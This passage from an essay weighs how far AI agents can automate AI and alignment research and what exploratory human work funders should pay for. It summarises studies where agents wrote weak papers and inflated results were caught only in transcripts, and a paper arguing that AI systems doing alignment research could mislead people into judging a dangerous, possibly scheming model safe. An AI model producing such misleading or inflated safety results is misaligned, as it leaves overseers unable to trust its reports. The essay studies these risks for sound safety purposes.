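They rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected their drafts in all 15 rounds of revision, and they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

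The study has limits. It covers only two questions, and the graders had already answered those questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the software around the model caused them. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve co-authors for predictions. Of the eleven who answered one question, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

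Choosing the question may be even harder. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent picked its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers thought the papers were good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents search for better training algorithms, but they found no fundamentally new method.

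Some evidence points the other way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work where it uses Claude. But Anthropic was describing incremental work between major changes of approach, and the few decisions people still make may be the most important ones. These results will also date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

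### Mistakes that nobody catches

Epoch's researchers caught the inflated results because they read the models' transcripts and could compare the results with a known method. Alignment research may have no such method. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even without intending to deceive them.

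Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, from fuzzy tasks, where experts disagree about what a good answer is. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. It would be unsafe to give a very capable system a chance to seize power just to see whether it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they can learn from the results about the real danger. Capabilities research has less of this problem, because developers can usually measure whether a model has improved. Automating research may therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, which would leave less time for slow safety research.

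The paper gives several reasons why AI mistakes could be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards models for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some mistakes will be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. AI systems can also produce more research than people have time to review, and people may be unable to follow some of their arguments.

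AI researchers may also all make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten AI-written papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on one assumption and would all be wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the chance is about 33%. The developer could therefore badly misjudge the combined evidence even if each paper's uncertainty is reported honestly.

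Other sciences eventually correct such errors through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. They suggest that researchers could either train agents on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or break a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate. Both approaches have unsolved problems, and current ways of splitting up a judgement don't deal with pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

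The paper shows how automated research could go wrong, but not how often it would. It acknowledges that human researchers also share assumptions and miss errors. Irving, one of its four authors, co-founded Resolution soon afterwards, so he evidently considers these problems a reason to work on automated alignment rather than avoid it.

### Which human exploration to fund now

Developers can train a model on well-specified problems by letting it try millions of times and rewarding correct answers. They have no such reward for choosing a good question, because the results take years, people disagree about which questions succeeded, and there are few examples to learn from. In a conversation with Wiblin in August 2026, Ord said that AI's ability to improve itself largely depends on whether progress comes from many small, measurable steps or from rare creative ideas. Models may already manage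 the small steps, but in his view they hadn't yet shown they could produce the rare ideas.

If AI continues to improve unevenly, choosing questions will take up a larger share of research time. Suppose a six-year programme spends two years choosing questions and four on proofs and experiments. If AI makes the proofs and experiments four times as fast, the programme takes three years, with two of them still spent choosing questions. On Kokotajlo's forecast, its chance of finishing in time rises from 37% to a little over half. OpenAI may already be seeing something similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff get 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every eight hours of human work, and that hard-to-automate tasks could come to limit progress.

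Funders should therefore put more of the money they spend on human exploratory research into finding questions, definitions and tests. A researcher who works out what would count as evidence that a model has stable goals gives AI agents a problem to work on and people a way to check the result. Paying someone for three years to raise a clearly defined score looks like a poor use of money, since AI may soon do the same work in days. A long theoretical programme is a better bet than before if AI can take over the proofs, but not if the researchers still need years to find the right definitions.

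A funder might instead save the money until AI can choose good questions too. Ord's point about better tools supports this, and it makes sense to keep some money back for AI usage. But AI might learn to choose questions only shortly before it becomes dangerous, which would leave little time to use the answers. People would also still have to judge the AI's choices. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the later stages of automation human researchers will act much like a funding body, setting broad directions and evaluating results produced by AI. Doing this well will require experience of exploratory research. Funders could pay to train people for this now, although the money will be wasted if AI arrives before the trainees are ready.

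Funders can also prepare for a programme to end early by asking researchers to record their dead ends, unproved guesses and reasons for each change of direction as they go. If AI then advances faster than expected, other people or AI agents could take over unfinished work.

### What result would settle the matter

An experiment could show whether people still choose better questions than AI does, though none can show when very capable AI will arrive. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports plans to repeat the Kirgis study regularly. Those repeats will show whether agents have learnt to answer open questions, but the design would have to change to test whether agents can also choose them.

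Experienced alignment researchers and AI agents could each propose questions from the same reading list. One AI system would investigate every question with the same budget, and experts who didn't know who had proposed each question would judge whether the result was worth building on. If 30% of the human questions and 15% of the AI questions led to such a result, the organisers would need about 120 questions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3,000 per question, the AI usage would cost about $720,000. Chips and the experts' time would be extra, but a field that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year could afford the total.

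The judges could still be wrong about which results matter, so they should look again after two or three years and count how many other researchers have used each result. If the AI questions did as well as the human questions both times, there would be much less reason to pay people to explore, except to keep them able to supervise AI. If the human questions did clearly better, funders would have a strong reason to support more people who are good at finding such questions.

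The organisers should also hide errors in some of the AI-written results, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for automated research in general, and see how many the judges catch. If the judges miss most of them, high scores for the AI's questions wouldn't justify letting it choose which questions to pursue.
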